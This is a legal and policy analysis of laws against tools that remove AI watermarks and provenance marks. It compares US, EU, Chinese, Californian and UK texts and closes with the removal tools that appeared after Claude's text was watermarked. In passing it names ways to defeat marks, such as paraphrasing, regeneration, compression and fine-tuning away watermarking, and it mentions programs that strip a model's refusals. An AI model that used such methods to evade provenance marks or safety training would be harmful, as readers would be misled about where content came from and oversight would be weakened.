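MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments can restrict dangerous open-weight models through the companies people depend on to get and run them. Users need a site such as Hugging Face for the weights, or servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can cover all of these. He accepts that some people would still find copies, but compares this with gun control and copyright, where bans reduce the conduct without ending it. He proposes such bans for models that fail a safety review, which is a much stronger reason to intervene than a missing mark.

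He is probably right about hosting sites. Most people download a model from whichever site they find in a search, and a business has good reasons to avoid an illegal copy from an unknown source. If the main sites offered only image generators that mark their output by default, many more images would carry marks, because most users have no reason to remove them.

MacCarthy's point about cloud companies is weaker for marking. A very large model may need several expensive processors, which few individuals own, but many image generators run on a home computer with a good graphics card. Even when someone rents a server, the cloud company often doesn't know which model is on it. To find out, the company would have to inspect its customers' files or the content they produce, and many customers would object.

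Hosts have sometimes removed whole classes of models. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for image models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded copies of more than 5,000 of those models to Hugging Face. One site can remove many models, but this achieves little if another large site accepts the same files. A rule that covers all hosts is better than one host's promise, provided the state enforces it.

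A copy on another site, known as a mirror, is also hard to recognise automatically. Hosts can compute a short fingerprint of a banned file and block uploads that match it. But the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single weight, and compressing or fine-tuning a model alters nearly all of its weights. To recognise an altered copy, a host would have to compare the weights or test what the model does, which takes far more computing than comparing fingerprints.

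**Peer-to-peer sharing** needs no hosting site, because users send pieces of the file directly to one another. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of the first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had shared them peer-to-peer. Meta sent copyright notices to websites and got some material taken down. US law gives websites a strong incentive to act on such notices, so a developer can benefit from a doubtful copyright claim without testing it in court. But Meta had no company to notify about the copies that users were exchanging directly.

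**Foreign sites** fall within California's definition if they offer downloads to its residents, but the law is hard to enforce against them. A Chinese host with no staff or property in the United States has little reason to fear a $5,000 penalty. If it blocked visitors from California, they could use a service that hides their location. MacCarthy concedes that offshore sites are the real enforcement problem and proposes international cooperation, particularly with China. Governments cooperate against child sexual abuse material, which is illegal almost everywhere, but they are less likely to cooperate over a landscape picture without a watermark, especially where the picture is legal.

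California's ban also covers only generative systems. A hosting site that removes every image generator that doesn't mark its output can still offer a program that erases marks from finished images, unless that program is a generative model. To stop this, the state would need a law on mark-removal tools.

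## How are bans on circumvention tools drafted, and where do they stop?

Most bans on circumvention tools depend on what a tool is for rather than all it can do. They can therefore cover a program sold as a watermark remover without covering every text editor, but they give toolmakers a reason to describe the same program differently. The best-known bans, in US and EU copyright law, protect the digital locks on copyrighted works, and a mark that only identifies content as AI-made is almost certainly not a lock. China forbids anyone to supply tools for maliciously removing AI labels. The EU's nearest equivalent binds only companies that sign a voluntary code, and a California bill with a similar ban failed in 2024.

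### The parts of a ban

Drafters of such a ban must decide whom it binds, what acts it prohibits, which tools it covers, what purpose or knowledge makes a tool unlawful, which controls it protects, and what exceptions to allow. A weak choice on one of these can make the whole ban ineffective. For example, a ban only on selling removal tools does not cover free downloads.

The usual template for bans on circumvention tools is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the United States adopted in 1998 to protect the locks on digital films, music and software. The table summarises the section's ban on tools, using the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*.

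| Part of the ban | Section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Who | Any person, in business or not |
| Conduct | Making, importing, offering to the public, providing or otherwise trafficking |
| Tools | Any technology, product, service, device or component, or part of one |
| Purpose or knowledge | Any one of three tests: design, other uses, marketing |
| Controls protected | Measures that control access to a copyrighted work or protect the owner's rights in it |
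| Exceptions | Among others, government investigations, making programs work together, and some research |

A ban covers a tool that meets any one of three tests. A tool meets the *design test* if its maker designed or produced it primarily to circumvent a protected measure. It meets the *other-use test* if it has only limited commercially significant purposes or uses apart from circumvention. It meets the *marketing test* if the supplier, or someone working with the supplier, knowingly markets it for circumvention.

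Suppose a programmer sells software that unlocks encrypted films and calls it a backup program. That name may avoid the marketing test, but the design test still applies. Adding a photo album wouldn't help much either, because the ban covers parts of products, and a court can consider the unlocking part alone.

Only the marketing test mentions knowledge. A supplier can therefore break the ban without knowing that any customer has infringed copyright, though a court may reduce the damages if the supplier had no reason to think the tool was unlawful.

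Section 1201 treats people who use circumvention tools more leniently than people who supply them. It forbids users to bypass a measure that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also exempt users of certain kinds of work from the ban on bypassing access controls. Those exemptions don't cover suppliers, so a user may be allowed to bypass an access control even though no one is allowed to sell them a tool for doing so.

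Anyone injured by a violation can sue and, without proving a loss, ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or service. If a court counted each copy of a tool separately, 1,000 copies would cost the supplier between $200,000 and $2.5 million. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial or financial gain, so someone who gives a tool away for nothing in return could be sued but probably not imprisoned.

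Section 1201 doesn't generally require manufacturers to make their products respond to other people's protections. A photo editor that doesn't respond to a hidden mark and loses it when the user saves the file isn't unlawful for that reason alone.

Congress made one exception that resembles today's AI rules. It required most new analog video recorders to include a particular copy control, which stopped them from making watchable copies of protected tapes. The rule exempted professional machines and second-hand recorders that had been lawful when new, and it didn't apply to Betamax recorders until 1,000 of them had been sold in the country in a year. Congress could impose this control on a fairly small number of manufacturers, whereas users can download an open-weight model and publish a modified copy.

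### Does an AI mark count as a protected measure?

A measure controls access under section 1201 only if, in its ordinary operation, it requires some information, process or treatment to be applied with the copyright owner's authority to gain access to the work. Encryption on a film meets this test because no one can watch the film without the key, but a watermark in an AI-generated picture does not, because anyone can open the picture with or without the mark.

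The ban also covers tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's other rights, such as the right to make copies. But it applies only if the measure prevents or limits the exercise of such a right. A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying a picture and only helps people find out where it came from.

There is often no copyrighted work to protect either, because a picture generated entirely by AI generally has no human author. Copyright may still protect a photograph that somebody altered with AI, but the mark would not restrict access to the photograph or prevent copying.

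Whether section 1201 covers safeguards against harmful content is a slightly harder question. A filter that blocks sexual deepfakes protects the people depicted, not a copyright owner. But a filter that stops a text model from reproducing song lyrics does limit copying, so its developer could argue that section 1201 covers a tool built to disable it. A company that ships an app with encrypted weights could also argue that the encryption controls access to a copyrighted program, or to the weights if copyright protects them. Open weights have no encryption to break, because the developer has already given everyone access.

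US courts have sometimes resisted the use of section 1201 for purposes unrelated to copyright. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* discusses suits over durable goods that critics considered anti-competitive. In one, a maker of garage door openers sued a rival whose universal remote worked with its products. A federal appeals court ruled for the rival in 2004, partly because nobody had shown a link between the remote and copyright infringement. Another appeals court declined to require such a link in 2010, so the point isn't settled nationally. An AI company suing over a watermark remover would face this objection, as well as the more basic one that a watermark doesn't block access or copying.

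Section 1202 fits marks somewhat better. It protects "copyright management information", including a work's title, author, owner and terms of use. It prohibits deliberately removing this information without authority if the person knows, or for a civil claim has reasonable grounds to know, that removing it will help somebody infringe copyright or hide an infringement.

Metadata that identifies only the AI model that made a picture probably isn't copyright management information, since it names no author or owner. But metadata on an AI-edited photograph might contain both an AI notice and the photographer's name. Someone who deletes all of it to sell the photograph as their own could violate section 1202 by deleting the name. The section would protect the AI notice only incidentally, and it has no separate ban on supplying removal tools.

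### The European version and the Nintendo case

Article 6(2) of the European Union's 2001 Copyright Directive has much the same three tests as section 1201. It covers more conduct, expressly including advertising a tool for sale or rental and possessing one for commercial purposes. It also covers tools that are "promoted, advertised or marketed" for circumvention, without specifying that the supplier must have been involved. The directive requires each member state to pass a law against such tools rather than binding toolmakers directly, so the details vary by country.

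For AI marks, the directive has the same limit as the American law. It protects measures designed to prevent or restrict acts that the copyright holder hasn't authorised, and a mark does neither. Article 7, the counterpart of section 1202, covers only information that rightholders provide. Like section 1202, it bans removing the information but doesn't ban tools for removing it.

For locks on computer programs, a separate EU directive from 2009 has a narrower ban, covering only means whose *sole* intended purpose is to help people remove or bypass the lock without permission. A tool with one genuine additional use could fall outside that ban, whereas a minor additional use isn't enough under Article 6(2).

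European courts also have to consider how people actually use a tool. The leading case is *Nintendo v PC Box* (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court*, 2014). Nintendo had put an encrypted code on its game cartridges and discs, and its DS and Wii consoles wouldn't run games without the code. This blocked illegal copies, but also lawful software from other companies. PC Box sold equipment that switched the protection off. Nintendo argued that people used the equipment mainly to play illegal copies, while PC Box argued that it let people play music and films and run independent software on consoles they owned.

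The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a protection system can be split between a game and a console. But it held that the law protects such a system only if it is meant to prevent acts that need the copyright holder's permission and goes no further than necessary. The Italian court hearing the dispute had to consider whether another system could protect the games about as well while interfering less with lawful uses, taking cost and practicality into account.

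The judges also said that evidence of how customers use a tool is particularly relevant to determining its purpose. The Italian court could examine how often people used PC Box's equipment to play illegal copies and how often they used it lawfully. Nintendo's intended use for its consoles was not the standard.

A similar rule for AI marks would protect ordinary software from a company that called every unapproved use circumvention, though it would be hard to apply. A website that removes marks can count its customers' requests, but it may be unable to tell whether an upload contained a watermark if the AI company keeps the detection key secret. The author of a downloadable program usually knows only how many people downloaded it.

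Measuring the *share* of unlawful use can also leave the more harmful tool legal. If 5% of a photo editor's 10 million users strip marks to deceive people, the editor has 500,000 such users, while a specialist remover with 10,000 users has only 9,500 even if 95% of them do the same. A purpose test would prohibit the remover but not the editor. That is probably right, because banning the editor would affect 9.5 million innocent people, but a ban on tools can therefore fail to prevent most removals.

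### The EU code covers only its signatories

Measure 1.2 of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's voluntary code of June 2026, specifically covers AI marks. Signatories agree not to place or make available on the market tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" the machine-readable markings on AI content, or to promote or advertise the use of such tools. A signatory would break the ban on promotion even by recommending someone else's tool.

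The main weakness is that the code binds only those who sign it. Providers of generative systems, model developers, and firms that sell marking or detection technology can sign, but an independent programmer who publishes a watermark remover has no reason to. The clause is useful mainly for stopping a large AI company from marking its own output while also selling a tool to remove the marks.

Its wording is also much shorter than that of Article 6(2). It refers to a tool's "purpose" without specifying whether this means the sole, main or just one purpose, or whose intention counts. It doesn't mention knowledge. A signatory that sells a program for testing how well watermarks withstand attack would have to argue that the program's purpose is testing, even though it tests watermarks by removing them.

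The clause also protects only markings "added to" content. It covers a program that removes the marking from a finished picture, but arguably not one that turns off the watermarking step before the model generates anything, because then there is never a marking to circumvent. An authority could answer that both programs serve the same purpose, but the wording fits removal better than prevention.

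Measure 1.2 also requires signatories to prohibit deployers and others, in their terms or documentation, from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata markings, except for legitimate purposes such as security audits and research. For systems and models under free and open-source licences, signatories need only advise users to follow this rule as best practice. This avoids the conflict between marking rules and open licences that arose in California, but it leaves users free to ignore the advice.

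The looser rules for open-source providers cover only what they tell users. A signatory that releases its models openly still must not supply or promote removal tools.

### China bans tools for malicious removal

China's ban is much broader. Article 10 of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, forbids any organisation or individual from maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing the labels the measures require. It also forbids providing tools or services for others to do so. The ban covers both visible and hidden labels and has no exception for free or open-source tools.

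Article 10 expressly refers to every organisation and individual, so it seems to cover toolmakers that aren't online service providers. They could argue otherwise because Article 2 applies the measures to labelling by online service providers, but that argument looks weak.

The measures don't define "maliciously". Someone who removes the label from a fake photograph of a flood to cause panic is clearly acting maliciously. The word is harder to apply to a designer who removes a visible label because it spoils a poster. Article 9 lets the designer ask the AI company for a version without the visible label. The company may agree if its service agreement explains the user's responsibilities, and it must keep records for at least six months. If the designer uses an independent tool to remove the label instead, the poster looks the same but the company has no record of the removal.

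This matters to toolmakers because some people remove labels to avoid paying. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review by the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina, which puts visible watermarks on free users' output but not on paying customers'. A tool that removes these watermarks may therefore serve people who don't want to deceive anyone. Whether supplying it counts as helping with malicious removal depends on what its users do and perhaps on what its supplier knows, though Article 10 doesn't mention the supplier's knowledge.

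The measures contain no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves the authorities to handle violations under other laws and rules. HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*, a law-firm briefing, also notes that the measures do not specify liability.

The Chinese internet regulator has nevertheless acted against label-removal services in its enforcement campaigns. OCPL found that removal tools were still available nearly ten months after the measures took effect, as open-source projects on GitHub and as paid services on the shopping site Taobao. Some AI companies' own editing services could remove the visible marks those companies had added. The review shows that a broad ban, backed by a powerful regulator, hasn't made the tools hard to find. However, it doesn't measure how many people used them before and after the ban, so it can't show whether the ban reduced removals.

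### California tried a test of capability, then a test of purpose

California came close to banning removal tools in 2024 with bill AB 3211. *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for an April hearing, described a version that would have banned any tool, application or service "capable of removing watermarks from synthetic content". The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was greater.

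A capability test is easy to state and hard to evade by relabelling, but it covers far too much. Rewriting sentences can weaken a text watermark, so a word processor is capable of removing it. Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill* pointed out that users could remove a mark by accident while editing, because they don't know which words carry it, even though the bill demanded marks that were as hard to remove as possible.

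The same version banned distributing open-source generative systems whose watermarking could be removed. Users can remove watermarking from almost any downloaded model, whether it is in the software or the weights, so in practice the clause was close to a ban on open-weight image generators.

By August, the bill had become far narrower. Its last version, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), banned tools "designed for the primary purpose" of removing provenance data from synthetic content in a way reasonably likely to deceive a consumer about the content's origin or history. It also cut the maximum penalty to $100,000 for each intentional or grossly negligent violation and $25,000 for any other.

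The deception condition protects some people who remove marks for good reasons. A newspaper might strip hidden data from pictures to make its pages load faster, while printing "AI-generated image" under each one. A program designed for this use would be unlikely to deceive readers. It is less clear how the condition applies to a general-purpose removal tool with both honest and dishonest users, because its supplier doesn't control what they publish.

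The Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on 31 August 2024, and it never became law. According to a California Legislature analysis, a May 2025 draft of AB 853 revived the ban on tools designed primarily to remove hidden marks, but without the deception condition. The draft would therefore have covered a dedicated removal tool even if its users misled nobody. The final act does not appear to include the ban.

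### Bills about removal, and laws about making images

The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), a bill usually called the COPIED Act, would prohibit certain acts but not tools. It would forbid anyone to knowingly remove, alter or disable provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Large platforms would face a stricter rule against removing the information or separating it from the content, with an exception for research into their own security.

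The form of a product therefore matters. If a fraudster downloads a program and uses it to strip marks from fake product photographs, the fraudster removes the marks, not the programmer. If the fraudster uploads the photographs to a website that strips the marks automatically, the website's operator arguably removes them too. The operator would still have to act knowingly and in order to further the deception, which would be hard to prove if the operator handles thousands of files without looking at them. The bill went to a U.S. Senate committee on 9 April 2025, the day it was introduced, and had moved no further by June 2026.

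The NO FAKES Act concerns unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or appearance. A Senate committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* (2026). People and companies that make or distribute such copies, and platforms that knowingly host them, could be liable. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) emphasises platforms' duty to take the copies down.

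The 2025 version of the bill also covered products and services, using three tests that closely follow section 1201: whether a product was primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, whether it had few other commercial uses, and whether it was marketed for that purpose. The bill would cover an app built to imitate one singer, but hardly a general voice generator. It would not cover a program that only removes the AI mark from a recording, because it makes no replica.

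The United Kingdom has taken a similar approach to sexual images. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating AI child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence was five years. The bill's definition of a tool included programs and electronic information, so it could cover model weights and LoRAs. This avoids the EU's difficulty over whether a component counts as an AI system. In December 2025 the government also promised to ban tools that digitally undress people.

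Laws against tools for *making* forbidden images may apply to some people who strip safeguards from models. Someone who retrains an image model to readily produce child sexual abuse material has adapted it for that use, whatever they call the retraining. The case would be much weaker against someone who writes a general program that makes any model refuse less often, since they may have had no particular kind of image in mind.

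### Five tools compared

Five example products help show how these texts differ. The *text editor* is an ordinary word processor. The *metadata cleaner* deletes all hidden data from photographs, mainly so that people can share them without revealing where they live. The *paraphrasing service* rewrites any text a customer pastes in. The *watermark remover* is a website that advertises a way to make AI pictures undetectable. The *fine-tuning library* is general software for further training, which can gradually remove a watermark in a model's weights.

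| Clause | Text editor | Metadata cleaner | Paraphrasing service | Watermark remover | Fine-tuning library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201 and Article 6(2) | No | No | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| The same three tests, if they protected AI marks | No | Unlikely | Depends on design and marketing | Yes | No |
| EU code, Measure 1.2, if the supplier signed | No | Unlikely | Depends on purpose | Yes | No |
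| China, Article 10 | No | Only if supplied for malicious removal | Only if supplied for malicious removal | Probably | Unlikely |
| AB 3211, early 2024 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| AB 3211, August 2024 | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, if likely to deceive | No |
| AB 853, May 2025 draft | No | Unlikely | No | Yes | No |
| COPIED Act | No | No | Only if it knowingly helps a deception | Only if it knowingly helps a deception | No |
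| NO FAKES Act and UK bill | No | No | No | No | No, unless adapted to make forbidden images |

Wording matters most for the paraphrasing service. A student might use it to improve an essay written by hand, an office worker to shorten an AI-written email, and a cheat to defeat a university's watermark detector. The service does the same thing for all three. It would probably pass a purpose test if its home page advertised clearer writing, but might fail if the page advertised text that no detector will recognise. AB 853 wouldn't have covered it either way, because California's marking duty doesn't extend to text.

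A broad ban could also create problems for metadata cleaners, which delete the hidden data in photographs. That data can reveal a person's home address, and AB 3211 itself required camera makers to let users leave personal information out. A cleaner that deletes everything will sometimes delete an AI mark too. Drafters could require cleaners to keep any AI marks they can recognise, but small developers would then have to keep up with changes to every marking standard.

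The fine-tuning library falls outside the bans for a different reason. The AI-specific bans mostly protect marks on content, while the library changes a model before it produces any. Someone can use it to stop a model from marking its output without ever removing a mark from a picture. The early version of AB 3211 tried to address this by restricting the open release of the model itself. A ban on the library would affect everyone who trains models for ordinary reasons.

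None of the mark-removal clauses protects refusal training or filters that block prohibited content. Someone could openly sell a program designed only to remove a text model's refusals without breaking any of these clauses, though other laws might apply.

### How far relabelling works

An obvious way for suppliers to get around a purpose test is to change the product's stated purpose. The watermark remover's owner could rename the website "Photo Refresh", delete every mention of AI detection, and advertise the same program as a way to improve old pictures. If the law had only a marketing test, these changes might be enough to make future sales legal.

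Section 1201 is harder to evade because a tool need meet only one of its tests to be banned. If a seller renames a watermark remover as a tool for restoring old photographs, a court can still consider how the programmer built it, or whether customers have much use for it besides removing watermarks. The programmer's notes may show repeated tests against a company's watermark detector, with changes that lowered the detector's score each time. If the program does little for old photographs, that is also evidence that it has little other use.

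But the other-use test was written for commercial products. It refers to "commercially significant" purposes or uses, which fits equipment sold in a shop better than a free program on GitHub. A court might accept that thousands of people protecting their privacy is a significant use even if nobody pays. Because the wording is open to argument, a drafter of an AI law would do better to refer to substantial lawful uses.

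Relabelling is also easier when other people do the advertising. A programmer might publish a neutral "image regeneration" tool, and a stranger might post a video showing how it removes watermarks. Under section 1201, the video counts as the programmer's marketing only if the two are working together and the programmer knows about it. Holding programmers responsible for every video about their software would be unfair, but the rule also lets a careful toolmaker benefit from publicity they didn't arrange.

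Some tools really do have many uses and don't need relabelling. OCPL notes that people can strip metadata with a screenshot or an image editor, and can damage invisible watermarks by regenerating a picture or compressing it heavily. Regeneration software can also sharpen, restyle and repair photographs. A purpose test would rightly permit it, even though it can do much of what a specialist remover does.

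A ban with well-drafted alternative tests would therefore work best against services that openly promise to remove marks, particularly paid ones run by a company. The ban could still reduce casual removal, since many people who will use a one-click website won't learn a more general program. People determined to remove marks could continue to do so with ordinary software that no sensible ban would cover.

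## Does current law reach an independent developer of a removal tool?

Current law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States probably doesn't stop an independent developer from publishing a tool that removes AI marks. The EU's AI Act binds the companies that offer AI systems, terms of service bind customers, and the laws on hacking and copyright protect other interests. Someone who uses the tool to deceive people can break the law, but usually because the deception would be unlawful even without the tool.

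### The Claude watermark and the tools that followed

In August 2026 Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the EU AI Act as the reason. Users can't switch the watermark off. It applies worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

The first removal tools appeared within days. Anthropic's help page hadn't yet named any model that carried the mark, according to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Guillaume Meyer, a Paris-based entrepreneur, built the first version of the best-known tool in about five hours, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (2026). By late September the tool had 22,200 stars on GitHub (roughly, public bookmarks), according to News Anyway's *AI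 Watermark Remover Goes Viral After Anthropic Rollout* (2026). Stars indicate interest, but they don't show how many people use the tool or whether it works. In mid-August, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that nobody could verify the developers' claims because Anthropic hadn't released its detector.

Meyer supports labelling AI content in principle, but he objects to this method, which he says "treats authorship as a binary thing". He writes his own text and corrects it with Grammarly, which uses AI, and he doesn't want the result to count as machine-written. His project's description limits the tool to content "you own".

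Many users had the same worry. Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* (2026) is a furious post by a blogger who wrote *Managing Humans* and uses Claude to edit and research books but not to write them. Complex reported that Peter Harrell, a lawyer and visiting scholar at Georgetown, called it ridiculous that a copy-edit could mark human writing as AI. The political scientist Maya Sen, who dictates and has AI clean up the transcript, expected Claude to become much less useful to her. The Indian Express' *How developers are trying to remove Anthropic’s AI text watermarks* (2026) suggested that employers might reject candidates because a detector had flagged their text.

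These complaints are only partly right. According to Anthropic, the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects 20 words in a 1,000-word essay, the other 980 are still the writer's, and a detector will probably find nothing. But if Claude translates the essay, it chooses every word, and the translation carries a watermark even though a person wrote the original. The detector also can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

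Writers have a better complaint about access to the detector. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it is available only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to businesses that need it for their own compliance. An ordinary writer therefore can't check whether an edited chapter carries the watermark. The privacy argument for removing the watermark is weaker, because it contains nothing that identifies the user.

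### Why the AI Act doesn't cover the toolmaker

The internet-law scholar Lilian Edwards concluded in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026) that Meyer doesn't breach the AI Act, because its marking duty applies to providers, not unconnected third parties. The EU's voluntary code bars its signatories from supplying removal tools, but an independent developer doesn't have to sign it.

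Some critics say that Anthropic marks more than the Act requires. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the Act exempts proofreading. Edwards replies that an exemption from the duty to mark isn't a ban on marking. She is right about the wording, so Anthropic doesn't break the Act by marking exempt text. The extra marking doesn't give developers a special right to remove it, but they don't need one if no rule forbids removal.

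Edwards's conclusion may not hold for a removal tool that uses an AI model to produce new text or images. Such a tool may itself be a generative AI system, whose provider would have to mark its output, which would defeat the tool's purpose. The developer could argue that the tool falls under Article 50(2)'s exemption for systems that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. A hobbyist who gives the program away is probably not subject to the duty either, but might be after starting to charge for it. News Anyway reported that Meyer was considering a commercial version.

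South Korea's law has a similar gap. AI companies there face fines of up to 30 million won if they don't mark their output, but the authorities have no legal basis to punish a user who removes the mark, according to Digital Today. China is the main exception, since it bans anyone from supplying tools for maliciously removing marks.

### Anthropic's terms of service

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between the company and the user. Edwards found nothing in them that plainly covers watermark removal. The nearest clause forbids users from interfering with Anthropic's services and gives "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" as an example.

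This clause probably doesn't cover the watermark. The watermark informs readers and does little to protect Anthropic's service, and a customer who changes a text after Claude has delivered it doesn't disrupt anything. Anthropic accepts that rewriting can remove the mark, and it would be strange if a customer broke the contract by rewriting a paragraph. Anthropic could answer that the watermark is one of its "systems", and that using a tool built for removal is different from ordinary editing. It could also settle the question by explicitly banning removal of the watermark, as signatories to the EU code are already asked to do for metadata.

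Even an explicit ban would bind only customers. Edwards thinks Meyer is probably a customer, but a developer could publish a removal tool without opening an account. Anthropic would then have to argue that the developer had induced its customers to break their contracts. English and American courts recognise such claims, but normally only if the developer knew about the contract and intended the breach. The claim also fails if removing the mark doesn't breach the contract.

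The company's simplest remedy is to close an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, revised effective 12 November 2026, is part of the contract. An automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes penalties ranging from a warning to loss of access. The summary lists changes on weapons and security research, but none on watermarks.

Closing Meyer's account wouldn't affect his tool, which anyone may copy and share under its open-source licence. If he is a customer, Anthropic could sue him for breach of contract, but it would have to prove a loss to recover substantial damages. Edwards very much doubts that Anthropic wants the hostility a lawsuit would bring.

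### Laws against hacking tools

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending that somebody will use it to commit certain other offences under the Act. Those offences are, broadly, unauthorised access to a computer and unauthorised acts that impair a computer or cause serious damage. It is also an offence to supply a program believing that it is likely to be used this way. The maximum sentence under section 3A is two years.

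Edwards calls section 3A an interesting route, but thinks removal tools probably aren't illegal hacking, since every text editor strips metadata. She expects intent to be hard to prove. A more basic problem is that the user normally commits no offence, because someone editing text on their own laptop has permission to use the laptop and change the text. A developer can therefore intend people to remove watermarks without intending any unauthorised access. The answer would be different for a program that broke into Anthropic's servers to steal the watermark key, or that altered files in someone else's archive.

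Prosecutors in England and Wales must also consider whether a case under section 3A is in the public interest, partly to protect security researchers. Edwards thinks the decision in a case like Meyer's would probably depend on whether the developer earned money from the tool.

Many other countries have similar offences. Parliament added the British one, section 3A, in 2006, long before the UN's cybercrime convention existed, although Edwards traces it to Article 11 of that convention. The older model is Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which covers programs designed or adapted primarily for illegal access, illegal interception, data interference or system interference.

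Under the convention, "data interference" includes altering or suppressing computer data "without right". Writers have a right to alter their own text, so the offence doesn't cover their removing a watermark from it, even though that seems to be a way of altering data. A separate offence, computer-related forgery, seems closer to the worry about AI marks because it involves altering data so that other people will treat false data as authentic for legal purposes. Article 6 doesn't apply to tools for committing that offence.

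Britain's Fraud Act 2006 is a greater risk for some toolmakers because it doesn't require any hacking. Section 7 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to make or supply a program knowing that it is designed for use in fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. A developer who advertised a watermark remover to people selling forged expert reports could be convicted. It would be much harder to convict a developer who offers the tool for users' own writing, as Meyer does, because suspecting that some users are dishonest isn't the same as intending them to commit fraud.

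### Copyright management information

A claim over the Claude watermark under section 1202, the US rule on removing copyright management information, would require a copyrighted work, a watermark that counts as such information, and a link to copyright infringement.

Copyright probably doesn't protect text that Claude wrote entirely. If a person wrote an article and Claude edited it, copyright protects the person's contribution, but the copyright owner is usually the one removing the mark and doesn't need anyone else's permission.

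Like metadata that names only an AI model, the watermark probably isn't the kind of information the law covers. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't show who wrote or owns the text, and would find it awkward to argue the opposite in court.

The link to infringement depends on what the person removing the information knew or had reason to know. Crusey's *Section 1202(b) and AI* describes this as part of a "double scienter" requirement, meaning that the person must act knowingly in two respects. Someone who hides that a machine wrote a blog post isn't hiding an infringement. A plagiarist who has Claude reword another writer's novel and then removes the watermark to conceal the copying comes closer to meeting the requirement, but the watermark still doesn't identify the novelist.

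Some courts also require the copy without the information to be identical to the original work. Under that rule, a tool that altered the text would give its user another defence. EFF, a US digital-rights group, defended the rule before a federal appeals court in a case programmers brought over AI-generated code. It argued that section 1202 protects information on existing works and doesn't create a general right to credit on new ones.

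Section 1202 doesn't ban removal tools, so a toolmaker would be at risk mainly for helping with somebody else's violation. Damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation are large enough to attract lawsuits. Recent cases have often targeted AI companies over their training data. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) reports that the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic in October 2026. They want $6.85 million under section 1202, the maximum for every song.

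### When the person removing the mark breaks the law

No general rule in the EU or the United States forbids people from removing a watermark, as Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark* also notes. A user's liability depends on what they do with the text.

Suppose a shop owner has Claude write 100 customer reviews, removes the watermarks and posts the reviews under invented names. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) bans reviews from people who don't exist, watermarked or not. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the penalty can reach about $50,000 per violation, so 100 reviews could cost up to about $5 million. Removing the watermarks isn't a separate violation, but it would be useful evidence of intent. Edwards expects consumer authorities to find it "quite a smoking gun".

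A freelancer could commit fraud by promising a client human-written articles, delivering Claude's text with the watermark removed, and taking payment. If the client didn't ask about AI and would have accepted its use, removing the watermark alone probably isn't fraud. A student who removes a watermark to cheat will more often face a university disciplinary panel than a court.

The EU's separate labelling duty applies whether or not content has a watermark, so removing the watermark doesn't breach that duty. A company can publish AI-generated text about public health without a label if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Barnes & Thornburg advises companies to document the review and warns that a grammar check isn't enough.

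A provider, by contrast, has to mark its output. A firm that sells a writing assistant built on Claude under its own name would breach Article 50(2) if it ran Claude's text through a removal tool before showing it to customers and added no mark of its own. The toolmaker wouldn't breach the Act merely by supplying the tool, because the Act has no general rule on accomplices, though national law might have one.

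In the United States, the FTC has tried to hold a toolmaker responsible for its users' deception. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. The FTC set aside the resulting order in December 2025, so a similar case over watermark removal looks unlikely for now.

Sellers face the more ordinary risk of liability for misleading advertising if they charge for "guaranteed undetectable" text without evidence for the claim. SC Media found that unverified claims of success were widespread in August.

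### Does a watermark that people can remove still comply?

Edwards thinks the existence of removal tools doesn't put Anthropic in breach, because the Act requires only what is technically feasible and text watermarks are inevitably vulnerable. She also expects Anthropic's watermark to remain useful, because most people won't bother with an outside removal tool.

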